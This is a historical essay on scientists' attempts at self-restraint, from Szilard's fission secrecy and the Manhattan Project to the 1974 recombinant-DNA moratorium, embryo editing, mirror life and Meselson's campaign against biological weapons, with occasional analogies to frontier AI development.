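Szilard had already begun by withholding his own paper on reactor design. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper. Turner had worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which he expected to be fissionable. He didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about a measurement of carbon, but this time Pegram took Szilard's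 side.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley physicists described the first step towards plutonium without having seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, chaired a small subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. He was writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit had complete control over what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

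Largely the same physicists had tried a similar scheme a year earlier and failed. One difference was that the German army was now pursuing the remnants of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed to persuade only the few editors who handled the papers, while Szilard had needed the consent of laboratories in several countries. And Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so physicists lost less by staying silent. Szilard had even suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. Researchers who want to hold back in peacetime, as the biologists behind the 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments did, must persuade their colleagues without the pressure of an invasion.

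The effect of the silence is harder to judge. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. German scientists concluded that graphite absorbs too many, gave up on it, and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

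Park, Herzele and Koeth reached a different view after going back to the German reports for *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). Physicists measure neutron absorption as an area, here in millibarns. Fermi's secret figure for pure carbon was 3.0, which Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in 1939. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested the best graphite that German industry made in quantity and put carbon at 7.5, just under the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the limit for a reactor. The problem was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. Modern calculations put Bothe's graphite at 7.7 with its impurities included, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite.

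Bothe would have learned from Fermi's number that his graphite was impure. Another German physicist found the boron in it within months anyway, and by February 1942 the German army knew about the boron but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Germany lacked clean petroleum coke, the raw material, and needed the coke it had to make steel. Keeping the plutonium paper secret was probably more useful, but Germany never got a reactor running that could make plutonium.

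MIRI's *New report* summarises the study of Szilard that Grace completed in 2015. She concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways things might have gone, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. Her conclusion fits the graphite story well. Wellerstein also credits Szilard with only modest success, but he thinks the campaign was Szilard's most important contribution because it grew into the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds.

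### Building the bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The letter at first led to a committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of 1945, records that the committee first met on 21 October 1939 and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was ready, and MIRI likewise reports that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. Popular histories still often start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, with this letter.

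The main push for an American bomb came from Britain. In 1941 a British committee concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, and sent a report explaining how. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He convinced Lawrence and others, and soon Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research, was convinced too. Bush took fission research away from Briggs's committee and pushed for a full bomb programme, which began in late 1942. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably the most important person in getting it started.

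A few people persuaded a few others, and a government that had been wasting time began to act. Ord calculates that the project at its peak employed a thousandth of the American population, well over 100,000 people. It spent $1.8 billion in its last three years, about 120 times the $15 million spent in the three years before. Bush had estimated it would cost $400 million. Very few people directed the project, chiefly Bush, General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the army, and Oppenheimer, who headed its laboratory at Los Alamos.

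The Manhattan Project had so much money that its directors did not have to be right about which method would work. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for a uranium bomb, and separating it took about 60% of the budget. Nobody knew the best way to separate it, so the project tried several methods at once. It also pursued a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium one, and it finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other.

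The state could do things that talent alone could not. In early 1941 Szilard repeatedly asked the National Carbon Company for boron-free graphite, and the company replied that the research would take longer than it considered desirable. In 1942 the physicist Norman Hilberry made the same request, but he could offer the highest priority in the war economy. The next morning an official called to say that Washington had told him to do whatever Hilberry said. Within the week the War Production Board had taken over the company's graphite capacity, and the engineers were soon running its furnaces hotter and for twice as long. The last shipment arrived in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi added it to his pile of graphite and uranium and produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

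He had come close in May, when a test pile reached a multiplication factor, *k*, of 0.995. This factor is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. At 0.995, a single fission leads to 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 in all before the chain dies out. If *k* is above 1, the chain keeps growing, so slightly purer material was enough to make a working reactor.

Park and colleagues make it hard to credit the result to better scientists. Fermi and Bothe burned samples of their graphite within two weeks of each other in January 1941 to measure the impurities, and both were puzzled by what they found. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping in the smoke, but a physicist at National Carbon dismissed the idea for much the same reason Bothe did. America had cleaner coke, from a refinery in Pennsylvania, and a government prepared to commandeer an industry for it. The German army reviewed its programme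 in February 1942, decided that it would not be decisive for the war, and handed it to a civilian ministry. The American bomb programme proper began months later, so the Americans were racing a rival that had already dropped out, under as much pressure as if the rival were still competing.

The Manhattan Project is therefore not a clear case of a competent few substituting for a competent society. Its leaders were a competent minority, but the wartime United States was also very good at industrial mobilisation. Wartime secrecy kept the work out of sight, though it did not always help. For two years the American programme overlooked the kind of uranium bomb that would work, until the British explained it. Their report explaining it had meanwhile been sitting in Briggs's files.

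### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942 Teller told a meeting of physicists in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and fusing more nitrogen until the reaction spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. Nautilus quotes him as saying he never believed it "from the first minute", and reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

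Oppenheimer took seriously the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and he crossed the country by train to consult Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints Compton's later remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, say the two men thought they needed further experiments to rule it out. By the first test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

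The best-known calculation, a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602, dates from August 1946, a year after that test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself wrote it. They reasoned that a reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and air is so transparent to these that the energy escapes. Konopinski and his co-authors defined a safety factor,

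*S = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain*,

and the atmosphere is safe as long as *S* stays above 1. Because the fusion rate was uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated it. Even so, *S* never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only above 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million.

That margin is for conditions no bomb of the time could come near. The report still ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen, without being told why, and found it less likely than the report had assumed. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in 1979 that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form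 of hydrogen, than seawater contains.

The scientists were right and, as far as anyone can tell, for good reasons. But all of these checks came from inside the weapons laboratories, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped write the reassuring report. Wellerstein isn't sure that the scientists relied on the same reasoning in 1945 as in 1946, since he has never seen a report that Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote in 1943. A reader's comment under his post cites the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian officials about the danger. If that is correct, a handful of people accepted a tiny risk of ending the world on everyone's behalf.

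Percy Bridgman, a physicist from another specialty, raised a similar worry before an underwater test in 1946. He doubted that any argument could justify even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe, and warned that people might turn against science if they learned that the case for safety had been flimsy. The physicists had a well-understood theory of how nuclei repel one another, but developers of advanced AI have no comparable theory from which to calculate a safety factor for a new model.

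### Trying to control its use

Most of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found papers showing that Germany was far from having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project when he learned of this. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists who stayed tested their bomb ten weeks later.

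The scientists in Chicago had largely finished their part of the work and had time to think about what would follow. CERN Courier recounts that a group around Szilard and James Franck warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb would not stay secret and that many nations would be able to build one. In June 1945 seven of them signed the Franck Report, which predicted an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a Japanese city. The report went to the Interim Committee, a small group that advised President Truman on the bomb, which rejected the demonstration.

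The committee had its own scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton. They reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also said that their colleagues disagreed, and that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. So the officials did consult competent people, who had spent three years building the bomb and who advised the opposite of what Szilard and Franck had urged.

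Szilard himself had taken both sides on whether to use the bomb. In a January 1944 letter to Bush, quoted in Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, he argued that political control would hardly be possible unless bombs had "actually been used in this war". By July 1945 he was collecting signatures for a petition against using them. His first draft opposed any use. The milder final text, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, said that atomic attacks could not be justified at least until the United States had published its peace terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. The Nuclear Museum counts 68 signers at the Chicago laboratory, while Hargittai gives the number of signers as 70. Groves strongly opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

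The seventy petitioners were a tiny share of a workforce of more than 100,000, although few of the others knew what they were making. Dividing the work into compartments to protect the secret also made it hard to organise a protest. The petitioners had very little to bargain with, either. In 1940 Szilard could withhold his own paper and ask others to withhold theirs, but by July 1945 the army had the bombs and hardly needed the scientists' further cooperation to use them.

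### A four-year lead

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans found no way to turn this four-year lead into lasting safety, though it was twice as long as the lead Yudkowsky's adequate AI project would need.

Spies helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, passed it the design of the plutonium bomb, and he was not the only spy there. In a large project, one disloyal person can be enough to break secrecy. If 1,000 people know enough to matter and each has an independent 99.9% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. Ord also reports an estimate by the head of the Soviet programme that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

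The Americans and British had also tried to stop others by buying up uranium ore. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade supply. This could only stop others temporarily, because low-grade ore is plentiful.

Bush saw early that the lead would not last. During the war he urged Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to plan for international control of the bomb, under which the United States would give up its weapons. In September 1945 he wrote to Truman that the secret lay mostly in details of construction and manufacture, and that if America tried to keep the science secret, Russia would learn more from America, partly through espionage, than America would learn from Russia. He also argued that the bomb gave no real leverage in negotiations, since everyone knew the United States could not use it. Wellerstein says many people, including military men, found international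 control reasonable until relations with the Soviet Union soured.

### How far experts shaped policy

The evidence that expert advice shaped early nuclear policy goes well beyond Bush's letters. Oliphant, Lawrence and Bush got the programme going. After the war, Truman backed the May–Johnson bill, which critics thought would leave atomic energy under military control. Szilard and many scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against the bill and helped to defeat it, and in 1946 Congress set up a civilian commission instead. Their persuasion changed an institution rather than a single decision.

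The scientists even got their most radical idea adopted as American policy. In 1946 a group whose leading scientific voice was Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority control all material that could be used to make a bomb. The government presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), conclude that radical schemes of control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, though the support may be tenuous and cynical. They think technical experts may play a critical role but need to be politically savvy.

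The scientists did influence policy, but their successes were on steps the United States could take by itself and without conceding anything to a rival, such as building a bomb or founding a civilian commission. They got much less when their advice meant giving up an advantage or depended on another government's consent.

In October 1949, soon after the Soviet test, the new commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Fermi and Rabi, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Hargittai notes that even Bethe, one of the hydrogen bomb's harshest critics, went back to Los Alamos to work on it. Szilard wanted the United States to build one because he feared that the Soviet Union was probably already doing so.

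## The recombinant-DNA moratorium and its successors

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. This recombinant DNA let them copy a gene from a frog or a fly inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 eleven of them asked scientists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied.

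Szilard had asked physicists only to keep their results secret, and he failed until war began. The biologists persuaded their colleagues, in peacetime, not to do the experiments at all. The moratorium is good evidence that a few experts can arrange a pause, but much weaker evidence that they could have sustained it.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put its genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object.

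In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, Grace (2015) reports that the call annoyed Berg but that he then asked other colleagues what they thought. One of them, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled that they considered a hazard unlikely but could not argue that the probability was zero. Berg put off the experiment that autumn. There was some reassuring evidence about the virus, SV40. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, it had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the available evidence on the several million people who received them showed no change in cancer rates.

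At first Berg's restraint mattered because hardly anyone else had the skill to do the experiment. That changed within about a year. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, and Mertz discovered that these ends will join any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Berg later said that a high school could by then make recombinant DNA.

In June 1973, Boyer told a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England, what the enzyme could do. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. The chairs found about half an hour on the last morning. The scientists who had not yet gone home voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and a smaller majority voted to publish the request. The Academy gave the job to Berg.

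By then other scientists were asking for plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA that carry genes from cell to cell. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some wanted to do the kind of experiment Berg had given up, which shocked him. He now faced something close to a weakest-link problem, because his own caution protected nobody if another laboratory went ahead.

Berg and six colleagues met at MIT for one day in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a geneticist, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter appeared in *Science* that July with four more signatures, including those of Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had developed the easy method together. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

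- making plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to form toxins, where they did not already have it
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before doing a third type of experiment, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. Baltimore later explained that the arguments against these experiments were vaguer, and that a stronger request would have made the whole statement harder to get accepted. So the committee based the moratorium partly on the danger and partly on what other biologists would tolerate. It also admitted in the letter that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

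### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 scientists came from the United States and about 60 from twelve other countries, including the Soviet Union. Berg chose the final list. A few lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Critics later complained that the health sciences had few representatives and environmental groups had none.

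Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. Berg later said that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and that it seemed better to stick to the immediate problem. Both men thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and they were probably right. But keeping to those questions also meant that the agreement did not cover the people with the strongest reason to ignore it. At the close, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. His government was then secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

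The scientists argued for three days. On the second, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, worried that the detailed safety rules one panel proposed would become law. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted a solution he called biological containment, which meant doing the experiments in bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group worked through that night and had drafted a design for a safer virus by morning.

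On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg to let him speak, explained that scientists might face negligence suits and workplace inspectors if their experiments hurt somebody. Dworkin recalled that the scientists were shocked by points a legal audience would have thought elementary. Berg believed the lawyers' session changed the outcome of the meeting, because people who had meant to carry on as before now felt they had to recommend something before they went home.

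The organisers worked through the night on a statement and presented it in the morning. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but the participants insisted on one and supported them overwhelmingly, with only four or five people voting against the statement as a whole. The opponents included Lederberg, as well as Watson and Cohen, who had been among the eleven people calling for the moratorium that the new rules were to replace. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

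The conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required people to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, and the highest required air locks and a shower on the way out. The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying genes for toxins or genes from the most dangerous germs, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

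The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. In mid-1976 it issued full guidelines, which laboratories had to follow to receive NIH money. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that for some experiments the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

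How safe that is depends on the quantity released. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about 100 of the weakened bacteria would survive a ten-millilitre spill, and about 100,000 would survive a ten-litre one. The bacteria were also tougher than their designers thought. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later repeated some of the tests and found that the weakened strains could live on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers.

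### Why everyone complied

Nobody enforced the moratorium, but it held until the conference seven months later. The field was small, and its leading figures all knew one another. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a voluntary consensus would be much harder to reach now that the community is larger and competition is fiercer. As with keeping secrets at Los Alamos, full compliance becomes less likely as more people are involved. If each research group has an independent 99% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 74% with 30 groups but only 5% with 300.

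Reputation probably counted for more in this field than in many others. Academic biologists do experiments to publish the results, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the work or admit the breach in print. The signers of the letter were also among the most respected people in molecular biology, and young scientists would have wanted their good opinion.

The halt was also short and narrow. It covered two types of experiment and left the third open, and everyone expected the conference to review it within a year. A biologist who waited lost some months but didn't fall behind his rivals, because they were waiting too. Some people waited longer than they had expected. Watson complained that by the time the rules were settled, his own experiments had been delayed for a couple of years, which he had spent thinking about regulations instead of science.

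Money and law better explain why people followed the guidelines afterwards. Baltimore estimated that NIH supplied over 90% of research funds at the time, and two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to require the same rules. Scientists feared lawsuits after Dworkin's talk and feared legislation even more. Brenner warned repeatedly that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them as self-serving and the government would step in.

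Asilomar is therefore a doubtful example of a competent few substituting for a competent society. A few scientists noticed the danger and wrote the rules, but a public agency enforced them, and scientists agreed to them partly because they expected Congress or the courts to act if they did not. In a society that could not plausibly threaten to intervene, the rules might have been much weaker.

Commercial interest was slight. The drug company Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar because it made insulin and hoped bacteria could produce it, but hardly anybody in industry yet knew how to use recombinant DNA. When companies took it up, they followed the guidelines voluntarily and, by Berg's account, more carefully than most universities. People living near their factories might otherwise have picketed, and the companies could afford secure buildings.

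Companies had a larger effect on politics. Berg recalled a senator telling his colleagues that he had never got through high school chemistry but wanted to prohibit the research, and said that many people shared this view. Berg thought that the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of stock ended talk of a ban. He concluded that publicly funded scientists should agree on rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". There are even fewer frontier AI developers than there were molecular biologists in 1974, which ought to help them agree, but they are companies under pressure to race each other.

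### Who should have decided

Many critics thought that the scientists should not have judged the risks of their own work. Watson himself said that the participants thought their own experiments were safe but saw no reason to assume that their neighbours' were. Pollack said he could see the danger in Berg's plan because he understood the technique but did not need it for his career. He admitted that if he had been using it, he would probably have found some excuse not to worry.

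Many of the biologists also knew little about handling germs safely. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Zinder's remark that most of the early researchers came from biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. Many still sucked up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged glass tube. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted having too little experience.

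In the scientists' defence, nobody else had raised the alarm. They drew attention to a danger in work they badly wanted to do, and only they knew about it early enough to act. Pollack's example suggests that the best judge of an experiment may be a scientist in another laboratory, who can follow the details and has no stake in the result.

Grace is more troubled by how few people controlled the decisions. The Academy had asked the organisers for recommendations based on the discussion, and they were not obliged to write down what the participants wanted. They edited the statement again after the vote, and one participant, Robert Sinsheimer, complained that the published report differed in several significant ways from what people had approved. The organisers also refused to print the plasmid panel's report in full, because they feared it would look like a minority report and invite outsiders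 to take over. Boyer called the whole conference a nightmare, and Cohen said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so.

Grace leaves open whether such tight control did harm. It may well have been necessary, since 150 scientists who disagreed with each other would not have drafted safety rules by noon on the last day. The lopsided votes suggest that most of them found the result acceptable, although the votes are weaker evidence if people were too frightened to dissent. But the organisers plainly cared about both safety and keeping regulation in scientists' hands, and Grace doubts that a group with such motives would have shut down much of its own field over a moderate risk.

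The public had almost no say. On the third day of the conference, a group of radical scientists called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until ordinary people could help decide. The conference participants never formally discussed the letter.

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant-DNA research at Harvard and MIT, at which Singer defended the new NIH guidelines. The council banned the research for three months, later extended the ban to six months, and appointed a review board made up mostly of people who were not scientists. After several months of study, the board concluded early in 1977 that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council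 agreed. The board's answer was much the same as the experts'. This was only one board, in a city with many academics, but it counts against the idea that a technical danger must be left to a competent minority.

### A danger that never came

By Berg's count, biologists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant-DNA experiments, and he knew of no documented harm to public health from any of them. NIH began relaxing its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by the 1990s most such experiments needed no special permission.

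It would be unfair to call the moratorium a mistake for that reason. Berg said members of his committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. A small chance of a very large disaster can justify a delay of some months, even if the disaster does not happen. Fredrickson, director of NIH when it issued the guidelines, likewise argues against judging the conference by the later safety record. Watson, however, came to regard the whole attempt at self-regulation as an error.

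The good outcome makes the case less useful as a precedent. The rules loosened as evidence came in, so they became easier to follow. Nobody had to insist for years that a whole line of research was too dangerous to continue, even as the rewards for continuing it grew.

Grace considers how the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Suppose that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. In the second case, the scientists would have needed to stop the work altogether. They did forbid a few experiments, but most of them could easily do without those.

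### Editing human embryos

Some of the same people tried again forty years later. CRISPR, a gene-editing method that spread quickly after 2012, made it practical to change the DNA of a human embryo, and a child who grows from that embryo can pass the change on. In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined a small meeting in Napa, California, that led to a public appeal against attempting this in patients. That December an international summit, whose organising committee Baltimore chaired, declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

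In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known something of his plans. At least one had objected in private, much as Pollack had objected to Berg, but He Jiankui went ahead and none of them warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

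Nearly everything that had helped in 1974 was missing. Many laboratories could use CRISPR, and fertility clinics worldwide could handle embryos. He did not depend on NIH for money and could keep the pregnancy secret until the birth. Unlike a biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium, he expected the announcement to make him famous. The norm was also vaguer than a moratorium because it set conditions for going ahead, and an ambitious man could persuade himself that he had met them.

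Berg had doubted that the Asilomar method would work on such questions. He told Grace that attempts to copy it for embryonic stem cells had failed because people disagreed about religion and ethics, which no experiment could settle. Similarly, scientists can measure how often embryo editing goes wrong but not whether society agrees.

The norm held after 2018. Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, and no one openly followed his example for the next few years. By late 2026, though, the norm had come under more pressure. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage and that other scientists feared what might follow. Demand for embryo editing is growing for a respectable reason. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a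 reality* points out that gene-editing treatments already save patients with severe inherited diseases, but these patients can still pass the mutations to their children.

*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its approach is a great improvement on He's because it is making its case openly before any birth. But it is trying to meet only the first of the summit's two conditions, and it has a financial interest in the answer. The law now restrains people more than any agreement among scientists does, and a company can lobby to change the law.

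### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be an organism built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble attacking them too. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The group asked scientists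 not to try to create them, and funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of its members had hoped to build mirror cells themselves but gave up the idea, as Berg had given up his experiment.

The mirror-bacteria group acted much further ahead of the danger than the Asilomar scientists, who by Baltimore's account spent little time on dangers more than five years off. In 2024 the group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a great deal of money and skill to make. Few laboratories could try, and a company has no obvious way to profit from mirror bacteria. In that respect they are an easier case than human embryos.

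A halt on mirror life is also harder because it has no natural end. In 1975 the scientists could promise to resume work under safer conditions. If the warning about mirror life is right, researchers will have to keep refusing to build it for as long as it can be built, even after the work becomes cheap.

They also have to agree where to stop. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees on the danger, yet reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. Individual mirror molecules don't pose this danger and may make good medicines, partly because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. Chemists would like to produce them more cheaply. One way would be to build a mirror-image ribosome, the machinery with which cells make proteins, but that would also be a large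 step towards a mirror cell. Many people therefore have good reasons to take the early steps towards a mirror cell, even though almost nobody wants to make one.

As of late 2026 the restraint has held, though it has hardly been tested. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, found some scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions on the research. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026), published in November, still described mirror organisms as hypothetical and reported on a possible way to detect them. A detector could help catch a leak early, but only after someone had built a mirror organism.

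## The renunciation of biological weapons

The biologists at Asilomar left germ warfare to governments. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly on the advice of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist best known for showing how DNA copies itself. Meselson had spent six years trying to put his argument to a president. He had no results to withhold or experiments to stop, so he could only persuade. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed the American decision, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

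### Too cheap to want

In the summer of 1963 Meselson took a temporary job at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a new American government body. His superiors assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about the subject and asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls touring Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare laboratory in Maryland, and noticing a seven-storey building with fake windows. A colonel told him the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

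Meselson thought the best reason to give up biological weapons was that they were cheap. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had a strong interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. By developing a cheap one, the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it.

In April 1969, Meselson told a Senate committee that a germ attack on a nuclear power would be lunatic (*Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*). People take days to fall ill, and germs do not damage missiles, so the victim could still retaliate in full. For a poor country without nuclear weapons, however, germs had real advantages. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, written that September, he added that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill the people across several thousand square miles. The United States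 could already destroy populations with its nuclear forces, so it would lose nothing by giving up the option of using deadly germs first.

Meselson admitted to the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. This hardly weakens his case, because the United States gains nothing from weapons that fail and less than other countries do from weapons that work. The weak point is the assumption that American restraint would influence other countries, though he claimed only that a binding commitment would reinforce existing restraints.

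### How the decision reached Nixon

For several years Meselson's papers had little effect. But he was friends with Henry Kissinger, who worked in the next building at Harvard and ate lunch in the same kitchen. After Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two met by chance at Boston airport. "What should I do about your thing?" Kissinger asked, and Meselson promised him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to Nixon. Meselson Archive's *1969* lists a letter dated 23 June in which Kissinger thanked Meselson for the book.

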